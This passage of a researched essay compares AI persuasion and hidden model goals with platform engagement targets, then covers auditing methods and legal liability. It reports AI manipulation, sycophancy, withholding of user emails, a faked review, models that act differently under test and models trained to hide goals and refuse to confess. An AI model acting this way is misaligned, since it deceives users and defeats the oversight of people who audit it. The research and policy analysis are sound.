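In the financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the secretly scored agent and 28.3% with the helpful one. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional decisions, they switched in 42.3% and 12.8% of cases. Adding the tactics made no significant difference. Participants then switched in 59.6% of financial cases and 41.5% of emotional ones.

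The tactics may have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial group, 28.9% of the people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the agent that had only the scoring system. Nobody had asked them about motives, so more may have been suspicious. The choices were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money.

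Researchers supplied the goal in all these experiments, so none of them tested how persuasive a model is when it pursues a goal nobody gave it. The model's knowledge and fluency would presumably be the same, but a company can try thousands of messages, measure which ones work and train the model on the results. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their AI some of this advantage by instructing it to use a strategy that had done best in earlier research. An agent with an unassigned goal would have to work out its own strategy, perhaps while hiding the goal from the company that runs it. Judged on skill alone, an agent pursuing the company's goal may well be more dangerous.

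### One model, different tasks

A model with a general disposition to manipulate people should do so in many kinds of work. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested for this with six models and 13,590 simulated scenarios. The models bargained over tokens, argued for false claims in debates, sold products, shared a common fund, sat on a selection committee and sorted email.

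The researchers ranked the models on each of the first five tasks by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. They compared each pair of rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs and was negative for four of them. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales.

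With only six models, chance can easily produce a high or low correlation for any one pair of tasks. The tests also had no human participants. Still, the average correlation is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to manipulate that some models have and others lack. Circumstances mattered more in several tasks. For example, how far the models misled buyers depended mainly on the product's quality, and an honest answer about a defective product would have lost the sale.

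Zaman and colleagues later added the email task, which resembles something a company might really do. The instructions hinted that messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against the model's performance. The researchers measured how much more often the model withheld those messages from the user than other important ones. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did so. Llama 3.3 70B withheld them about 20 percentage points more often than other important messages, even when the instructions also told it never to let the topic affect how it handled a message.

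A model can therefore pass a test of its sales talk and still hide emails. This makes an unassigned goal harder to detect by testing, but it is also slight evidence that today's models don't have a single manipulative agenda that they follow in every setting.

### What happens outside the laboratory

Most of the 13-point change that the AI produced in a quarter of an hour wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. More of the effect lasted in the 2025 experiments on political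 persuasion, where 36% to 42% remained after one month.

A single conversation is a poor model of daily use of an assistant, because later conversations might renew or build on its persuasive effect. Nobody has measured this well. If repetition does matter, it favors whoever controls a widely used assistant, which for now means companies.

The participants also heard from only one persuader on each policy before they answered. In an election or a price war, both sides can rent the same model, and their efforts may partly cancel out. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) offers weak evidence of this from a study of 83 people. Of those who met chatbots that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who met a balanced set of chatbots. The study was too small to show how much competing messages protect people.

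People outside an experiment can also ignore the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could end a conversation after two exchanges, but they had volunteered to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* treats the need for people to opt in as a fundamental difficulty for AI persuasion. The difficulty is smaller for an assistant that people already consult about their work and health, because they start the conversation themselves.

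Warning people what a chatbot is trying to do might weaken its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment with 1,500 people, that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade them reduced its effect by about 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying only that it was an AI made no difference. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning did not detectably weaken an AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories. Facts drove that effect, and people may have found them convincing whatever the AI's purpose.

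To the extent that such warnings work, they work better against a company's goals than against an assistant's own. A law can require a company to disclose that its assistant promotes certain hotels, but no one can write a warning about a goal the assistant isn't known to have.

### People reached before someone stops it

The goal's source may also affect how soon the influence ends. If it ends as soon as someone detects it, and every contact is with a new person, then

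people reached = contacts per hour × hours until detection

A canvasser who spends 14 minutes on each conversation can talk to about 4 people an hour. A thousand copies of a model working at the same pace can talk to about 4,000. If someone detects the influence after 10 hours, the canvasser will have reached about 40 people and the copies about 40,000.

The copies reach 4,000 people an hour whether a company chose their goal or nobody did. But suppose people take 100 hours to detect a goal nobody assigned and only 10 to detect a company's. The extra 90 hours would expose 360 more people to the canvasser and 360,000 more to the copies. Speed and scale multiply the effect of the slower detection, though they don't cause it. The harm from an unassigned goal could therefore grow as agents become faster, even if the delay in finding it stays the same. The length of that delay depends on who can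 see what a system is trying to achieve.

Detection doesn't always end the influence, though. A company knows its own engagement target from the first day and may keep it for years. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding posts for angry reactions, while OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A better calculation adds the time between noticing the influence and stopping it. With invented times and the same 4,000 contacts an hour, it gives:

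| Type of influence | Hours to notice | Further hours to stop | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unassigned goal with obvious effects** | 48 | 24 | 288,000 |
| **Unassigned goal with hidden effects** | 4,000 | 24 | 16.1 million |
| **Profitable goal that the company chose** | 0 | 8,000 | 32 million |

In this example, the company's goal reaches the most people because the company does not want to stop. An unassigned goal would reach more people only if it stayed hidden for longer than the company could resist pressure from regulators and customers.

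Influence that affects few users can go unnoticed for longer. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who rewarded it. At that rate, 4,000 contacts an hour would include 80 people at risk. If the company took 4,000 hours to notice, the total would be about 320,000, more than in the case with obvious effects.

The calculation overstates the harm from large deployments when users discover a fault themselves, as they often do, because discovery then depends more on the number of conversations than on the number of hours. If one conversation in 50,000 leads to a complaint that the company takes seriously, an average of about 50,000 conversations will take place before that complaint, whether one copy holds them over many months or a thousand copies hold them in half a day. Running more copies therefore brings forward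 both the harm and its discovery. Speed does more damage when discovery depends on a fixed schedule, such as a yearly audit, or when staff need several days to investigate.

### One fault in many copies

Rival companies and political parties often try to steer people in different directions. One airline's advertising draws travellers away from another's, and opposing parties buy ads in the same week. By contrast, copies of one AI model share the same training, so a goal that arose by accident during training could be present in all of them.

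A simple calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose 100 assistants each push their users' opinions on some question by 5 points, up or down, and have equal numbers of users. The typical size of the average push across all users is

5 × √(1/100 + 99/100 × ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely the assistants' directions agree, from 0 when they are independent of one another to 1 when they are all the same.

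| Agreement between assistants (ρ) | Typical average push, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 5.0 |

When the assistants push in independent directions, most of their influence cancels out across the population, although each user is still pushed 5 points. Even slight agreement between the assistants more than triples the average shift across the population.

Companies sometimes want the same thing from people, however. Airlines compete over which ticket people buy, but video apps all want people to watch for longer. On time spent online, ρ is probably already high because of the profit motive. Rival companies may also run their assistants on the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's developer could give one customer an advantage over another by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A fault that the developer never noticed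 could have the same effect, and people wouldn't avoid it by switching to another company's assistant that runs on the same model.

A shared fault doesn't have to push everyone towards the same belief. GPT-4o flattered people in general, which would have moved each person further towards what they already thought. The agents that AISI tested shared a model, but a tendency to press for approval would lead copies with different tasks to press different people for different things. Zaman and colleagues' results also suggest that a fault might appear in one kind of task and not in another.

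A goal that nobody assigned to an AI model would push a whole population in one direction only if every copy of the model had the same goal. The clearest example is an assistant that had learned to keep people using it. But the company would profit from users' dependence on it, and competing assistants might have been built to encourage dependence too. A shared goal that served no company, such as making people trust AI systems more than their own doctors, would differ more from what the profit motive produces. None of the experiments or incidents so far has shown a model with such a goal.

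Shared training also makes a fault easier to repair once someone has found it. OpenAI ended the flattery for all its users by withdrawing one version of a model, whereas a regulator who wants to stop video apps from maximising watch time has to change the behaviour of every company that makes them.

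## Who can see what a system is trying to achieve

How long harmful influence lasts depends partly on how soon someone works out what is driving it. A company that ranks videos by watch time knows what its system is aiming for, though it may not tell anyone else. But if a company's assistant has accidentally learned to seek approval, the company itself may not know.

| | A platform's engagement target | A goal that a model learned by accident |
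|---|---|---|
| **The firm** | Can read it in its own files | Has to infer it from tests |
| **A regulator** | Can demand the files, though the firm may resist | Can demand the test results, but the tests may have missed it |
| **An outside researcher** | Has to infer it from what people see, unless the files come out | Has to infer it from the model's answers, usually with less access than the developer |

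### What a platform has on file

A platform's staff have to write down its objective because engineers can't build a ranking without one. The ranking's weights are in the code. Before changing a weight, the company usually runs an A/B test, trying the change on some of its users and recording what happens. Managers set numerical targets for their teams, and people argue about them in emails. Anyone who could read all this would know fairly precisely what the company wanted the ranking to increase.

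Companies have reasons to keep these files secret, since competitors could copy the ranking and spammers could exploit it. But whistleblowers and lawyers can sometimes expose the files. The documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed how Facebook had weighted angry reactions, and lawyers have shown juries other companies' internal documents.

Without such documents, outsiders have to infer a system's goals from what its feed shows people, as Milli and colleagues did with Twitter. That has become harder. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter withdrew academics' free access to its data in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

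### What European law lets researchers ask for

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two ways researchers can get data from them under Article 40. Researchers apply to the company for data that anyone can see on the site, but a regulator has to vet them before they can get internal data.

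A platform's internal data could show what its ranking system is meant to achieve. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data researchers can request, including the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations and the results of its A/B tests. A company can't refuse a request just because the data are commercially sensitive, but it can ask for tighter conditions, such as requiring researchers to study the data inside a secure system without taking a copy.

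Researchers who want a platform's data must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to children or elections. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, usually Ireland, makes the final decision and, if it approves, sends the company a formal request.

This process opened on 28 October 2025 and has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok's data on the first day. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator turned the team down on five of seven points, although two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May. In mid-September, the social scientist Katrin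 Weller said in a talk that regulators had not yet approved any applications, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Platforms have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are still superficial, so applicants have to guess what to ask for.

Researchers have also had to fight for access to public data, although the route to it has existed since 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of their requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) notes that anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 or more a month. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise of free access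 and faster decisions, but Samuel (2026) objects in *X's Data Access Remedies* that nobody outside knows how X will vet applicants.

Public data can show what a feed promotes but not why the company built it that way, and the data have gaps. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which the platforms' official research tools left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) explains that these documents measure companies against the act's list of risks and don't establish whether users are safe.

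Regulators have got further than researchers in seeing what a system is trying to achieve. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed breaks the DSA by drawing people into long runs of videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials consider this the first time EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* adds that TikTok's algorithm put viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something. The Commission suggested, among other changes, that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos.

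TikTok rejects the finding, which isn't final. In Britain, Meta, TikTok and X are contesting demands for data from the regulator Ofcom, which X calls the most burdensome it has received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). Still, a regulator that wins such a dispute can point to a particular setting and tell the company to change it.

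### When nobody wrote the goal down

The same law will soon cover a chatbot. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties this brings. Researchers could then request data from A/B tests of new versions. Such data might have exposed the pressure towards flattery in GPT-4o.

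Those records would show what OpenAI wanted from the model. If the model had learned some other goal by accident, OpenAI would have no record of it. Under the Commission's regulation, a company can justify not supplying data by showing that they don't exist. A request for records of such a goal would therefore fail even if the company cooperated fully.

A developer has extensive records of how it trained a model, including the training data and the rewards. But training produces billions of numbers, called parameters, and the developer can read them all and still not know what goals the model will pursue. The developer has to infer those goals from the model's behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity.

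Behaviour is the most direct evidence of a system's goals, because it is what affects people. Testers can vary a situation and see which outcome the model keeps favouring. The main weakness is that two different goals may produce the same behaviour in every situation the testers try. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun seemed to be going for the coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent usually still ran to the end.

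Testers can also miss rare behaviour. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that any given fault appears in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A fault that common would escape all 3,000 checks only about 5% of the time (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). But if the assistant has ten million conversations a day, it could still go wrong in nearly 10,000 of them. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, which wasn't true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario.

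Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This can reveal a plan, as it did when the AISI agent worked out how to time its fake review. But training mostly rewards the result, so the written reasoning may leave out what led to it. A developer that penalises a model for writing down bad plans may teach it to leave them out while still following them. In 2026 developers reported that written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what their models were doing.

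Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Some patterns of activation correspond to recognisable ideas, such as flattery or being tested, and researchers can strengthen or suppress them to see how the model's behaviour changes. This evidence doesn't depend on the model describing itself honestly, but it is hard to interpret. A pattern related to AI regulation may show that the model is processing that subject, but not whether it is trying to turn people against regulation.

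### Looking for goals that researchers planted

Researchers can test how well these methods work by planting a goal in a model and seeing whether other people find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and co-authors trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

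This showed that people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model is hiding, but it involved only one model and four teams, who couldn't repeat the exercise because they now knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which could start afresh each time, on 56 models with planted behaviours.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of a model. One behaviour was trying to make users emotionally attached, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

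The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using conversation alone. It reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, including flattery and attempts to build emotional attachment. An assistant that had learned to make people depend on it might therefore be among the easier to catch, at least if it did this with everyone.

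Behaviour aimed at a particular group was harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the tools for examining activations helped. When the investigator could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to test.

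The best tool overall raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another model to write many fragments of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examined or changed activations generally did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on models with the stronger training.

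One of these tools, which pushed a model's activations towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. In other cases the tool found good evidence but the investigator failed to interpret it. For example, activations in a model that cheated on programming tests pointed to the format of those tests, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about code.

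The models that were hardest to investigate had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool did more than 2.1 percentage points better than conversation. A model that picks up a goal by accident might resemble these models more than the ones that learned from documents, because nobody would have given it a written description of the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their models best represent future ones. A behaviour planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than one that developed gradually, though a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also find more.

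In an ordinary audit, nobody knows in advance whether the model has a hidden goal. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models have one, and that an audit detects 58% of those but also raises a false alarm about 10% of the others. Apart from the 58%, these figures are invented. The audit would flag about 12 models correctly and 98 wrongly, and about 8 of the 890 models that passed would still have a hidden goal. Researchers who plant a goal in a model can check whether auditors found it, but auditors of other models need further experiments to confirm a finding and can't be sure they have found everything.

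### Whether agents are easier to investigate than platforms

People sometimes learn what an agent did much faster than what a platform did. An agent's transcript records its actions and often its stated reasons, and AISI reviewed all 122 runs within hours or days. The public didn't learn how Facebook had weighted angry reactions until about four years after the company began doing it. Stravato Emes notes that enforcement proceedings take one to three years, by which time the platform may work differently.

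So agents aren't always more opaque than feeds. But AISI had the transcripts because it ran the agents, and it chose to publish what it found. A company that runs agents can keep their transcripts secret, just as a platform can keep its ranking weights secret. Shambaugh had to reconstruct most of what happened to him from public traces.

A transcript is also most useful when the unwanted goal is limited to a single task. The record contained the AISI agent's whole plan to win over the maintainer, so investigators could follow it, but they couldn't tell what the agent had believed about its situation. If an assistant had a goal that lasted across tasks, each transcript might show only a slightly biased recommendation with a plausible reason.

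Platforms themselves don't fully understand their systems. Facebook and TikTok knew their targets but only partly understood the effects. Facebook's data scientists didn't confirm until 2019 what a weight introduced in 2017 was promoting. TikTok identified some of the problems with its feed in its own risk assessments, but the Commission thinks it didn't analyse them properly. Stravato Emes argues that even complete platform data would show which videos a person saw but not how those videos affected them.

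A company can also be unaware of a strategy its own ranking system has learned, such as polarising users to get more clicks, as one simulated recommender did. Carroll and colleagues note that designers don't fully understand how such systems behave and may not recognise a manipulative strategy. In both feeds and agents, the difficulty comes from a goal or strategy that training produced without anyone choosing it.

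Companies can keep the goals they set secret, such as an instruction to a booking assistant to favour certain airlines. But somebody at the company knows about that instruction, so an employee can leak it or a court can order the company to hand it over. If the assistant has a goal nobody assigned, its developer may not know about it, in which case even honest staff can't disclose it.

That ignorance arises only with unassigned goals, but the company can partly control it. A developer that tests its models carefully will find some goals that a careless one would miss, and a developer that profits from a model's behaviour may prefer not to look. Laws on access to data can let outsiders see which tests a company ran and what it ignored, but someone has to investigate the model itself to find a goal that those tests missed.

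## Who answers when people are steered

Finding out what a system is aiming for matters partly because someone may then have to pay for the harm it does. When a platform's ranking harms people, they can sue the company that chose its target. An AI agent has no money and can't go to prison, so a court has to look for a person or company behind it. The 2026 cases against social media companies show how much a penalty can achieve even when everyone knows whom to sue.

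### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman (KGM in court papers). She testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jury found the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users.

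Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore sued over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems. It did not have to be the only cause. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which never mentioned social media as a factor.

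Internal documents helped her case. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Duffy adds that Meta allowed beauty filters after employees and 18 experts had warned that the filters could be harmful. These documents showed the jury what people at the company wanted and knew.

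The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million to punish the companies, and made Meta responsible for 70% of the total. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, so a higher court could still reverse the result.

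A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for young people. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

In August a New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal idea that traditionally covers things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. He ordered the company to pay a further $567 million for the harm. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes him comparing harm to children that spreads beyond the platforms to pollution that spreads beyond a factory. He also ordered Meta to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with children in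 the state. Meta said it would appeal.

Biedscheid limited the hours that under-18s can spend on the platforms and banned notifications at night and during school. But he concluded that Section 230 and constitutional free speech protections barred him from ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta would therefore have to pay for the effects of its feed but could keep ranking posts as before.

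### Whether design can be separated from content

Mike Masnick, who has criticised Meta for years, thinks the March verdicts against the company should alarm people. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he argues, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. He concludes that these features do harm only through what users post, which a service isn't liable for under Section 230. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the line between design and content "illusory", because a platform's design choices are mostly decisions about how to present other people's posts.

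The thought experiment shows that design needs content to do harm, but design may still add to that harm. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter and found that engagement ranking showed people angrier tweets than chronological order did. Stray and colleagues slightly reduced hostility between parties by re-ranking feeds. So the order a company chooses can affect people even when the company writes none of the posts.

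Masnick could accept this and still object that choosing an order is what editors do. Every search engine ranks its results and every forum sorts its posts, so a rule that lets people sue over the order could apply to a hobbyist's website as easily as to Instagram. Meta can afford years of litigation, but a small forum may have to close before it wins. This is a good reason to define the forbidden conduct narrowly, for example by requiring proof that a company knew a feature was harming children and kept it.

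Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that someone else provides, but an AI agent composes its own messages. So a company whose agent deceived a customer would probably find it harder to argue that someone else provided the information.

### Whether penalties of this size change conduct

Meta made about $16 billion in profit in a recent quarter, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). That is roughly $176 million a day. At that rate, Meta would take the following times to earn enough for each payment.

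| Case | Meta's payment | Time to earn it | Position by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles verdict** | $4.2 million (70% of $6 million) | 34 minutes | Meta has appealed |
| **New Mexico jury, March** | $375 million | 2 days | Meta has said it will appeal |
| **New Mexico judge, August** | $567 million | 3 days | Meta has said it will appeal |
| **Settlement with the states** | Up to $17 billion over ten years | 97 days | A judge has approved it |
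| **New Mexico privacy case, October** | $25 billion | 20 weeks | Meta has said it will appeal |

The economist Gary Becker set out a simple way to think about penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money gains from manipulating people when

*G* > *p* × *F*

Here *G* is the extra profit from the manipulation, *p* is the probability that the company pays a penalty, and *F* is the size of the penalty. Suppose a feature that keeps teenagers scrolling brings in an extra $500 million. If the company has a 10% chance of paying a $2 billion penalty, its expected cost is $200 million, so it still expects to gain $300 million. To remove that gain, a court would have to raise the penalty to $5 billion, or regulators would have to raise the chance of paying it to 25%.

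By this reasoning, a single $6 million verdict changes very little. But the Los Angeles case was a test case, and Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that about 9,800 personal injury cases are pending against the four largest social media companies. He cites anonymous sources, via Bloomberg, for the $7 million that Meta paid to settle with two teenagers in October. At that average of $3.5 million per case, the pending cases would cost about $34 billion in total. The average is probably too high for ordinary claims, because lawyers tend to choose strong cases for early trials, and one later plaintiff dropped their claims against Meta without a settlement. School districts' claims could cost much more.

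Meta's $25 billion penalty in October is large enough to matter in the formula. The case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles. New Mexico's lawyers asked for $35 billion to $40 billion because they thought Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, which is weak evidence that the penalty was too small. Investors may have expected a larger penalty or thought Meta would win on appeal, and Meta was also due to report earnings that day.

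Meta's penalties of $375 million and $25 billion were for misleading the public, the first about child safety and the second mainly about privacy. A company could avoid such penalties by describing its feed honestly while still ranking by engagement. The Los Angeles verdict and the public nuisance ruling deal more directly with how the platforms influence people. Together they would cost Meta about $571 million, a small fraction of the $25 billion October penalty.

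The settlement with the states changes the product itself. Under-18s will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists an option to use a feed that isn't personalised and an independent auditor with wide access to information. The time limit would stop a teenager who opened Instagram for one clip from scrolling into a third hour, whether or not Meta thought the extra hour was worth a fine.

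Kopp (2026), in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, replies that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it will still have the same reason to hold young people's attention. Kopp, who works for the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, calculates that the yearly payment equals about ten days of profit. She points out that much of the protection depends on Meta's own systems to identify who is under 18, although Meta has a commercial interest in whom they identify. The time limits are still a real change, but Meta keeps its incentive to hold the attention of adults, and to do so through any new features the settlement doesn't mention.

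Settlements can also make later penalties less likely. Snap, the last company left in the second Los Angeles trial, settled two days before opening statements were due. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Researchers and other families then can't read those documents, so the formula's *p* is lower for conduct that nobody has discovered yet.

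The formula leaves out the people who make the decisions. A manager may receive a bonus for this year's engagement figures, while shareholders pay a penalty years later. New Mexico, for example, brought the Cambridge Analytica case in 2021 and won its penalty in 2026. Fining a company deters the manager only if the company passes the cost on to the manager, for instance by tying pay to safety as well as growth.

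### How a penalty reaches an agent

An AI agent's choice between honesty and manipulation can follow a similar comparison. In the simple model of an agent that needs someone's approval, the agent manipulates when the gain from manipulation exceeds its learned restraint, or *V* × (*q<sub>m</sub>* − *q<sub>h</sub>*) > *c*. The inequality has no term for a fine, so a fine affects the agent only after a person responds to it. A developer that fears a fine can train the model to have stronger restraint. An operator can have someone check the agent's messages, which makes manipulation less likely to work, or can take away the agent's access to email.

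This is true even of an agent that cares about money. The agents that ran simulated vending machines for profit had no reason to fear a consumer regulator, because the simulation didn't include one. If their operator had deducted $50 from an agent's balance for each refund it unfairly refused, the agent would have had a profit motive to pay refunds, but only because the operator had added the penalty.

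If the agent had an unassigned goal, such as winning people's approval, the deduction might have no effect because the agent wouldn't care about the balance. It might care about being switched off if it understood that a fine could lead to that, but it could avoid this by hiding its conduct instead of stopping it.

A company that faces liability for its agent must decide how much to spend looking for faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a harmful hidden tendency, which would lead to $200 million in penalties if the company released the assistant. Suppose also that testing finds such a tendency 58% of the time, the best rate that Sheshadri and colleagues' AI investigator achieved on planted behaviours. Testing would then save $11.6 million on average (0.10 × 0.58 × $200 million), so it is worth buying at any lower price.

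With a $2 billion penalty, the company would pay up to $116 million for the same tests, but the tests would still miss 42% of hidden tendencies, leaving a 4.2% chance of trouble. The larger penalty would reduce that chance only if the extra money bought better tests. The company could also decide to wait, because a 4.2% chance of paying $2 billion costs $84 million on average, and it would expect to lose money if it released an assistant likely to earn less than that.

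A badly designed rule could discourage developers from testing at all. Jurors in Los Angeles saw what Meta's staff had found out about its products, and a developer's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to test. To avoid this, the law has to make a company liable for what a careful developer would have discovered, as well as for what its staff wrote down.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a problem for ordinary ideas of responsibility. People usually hold someone responsible for an action only if that person knew what was happening and could control it. The maker of a simple machine can predict what it will do, and the operator who follows the manual controls it. But a machine that keeps learning may act on rules it acquired from experience, which its maker never wrote and its operator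 can't read. Matthias thought it unjust to blame either of them, and that society would therefore have to give up these machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

The developer of the phone-contract assistant rewarded only good choices, but the assistant learned to win agreement. If a customer then buys an expensive contract that doesn't suit her, nobody intended it, and perhaps nobody foresaw it. The executives in Kaley's case knew far more, because staff and outside experts had warned them about the filters.

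The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) reply in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law doesn't need to find an intention in the machine. It often judges people by an objective standard, which compares their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian may be liable if a careful driver would have braked in time, whatever this driver was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would judge AI systems by such standards and hold the people and companies that design and use them liable for the risks. They add that replacing a human agent with an AI shouldn't reduce anyone's duty of care. A shop that is liable when a salesperson hides a contract's drawbacks should also be liable when its AI assistant hides them.

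An objective standard is better at settling who pays than who is to blame. Matthias could agree that the shop owes the customer her money and still say that nobody at the shop did anything wrong. The law has long made people pay for harm that wasn't their fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving. A customer who wants compensation loses little if nobody is to blame. Someone whose reputation an agent has ruined may also want a person to admit doing wrong, and an objective standard can't provide that.

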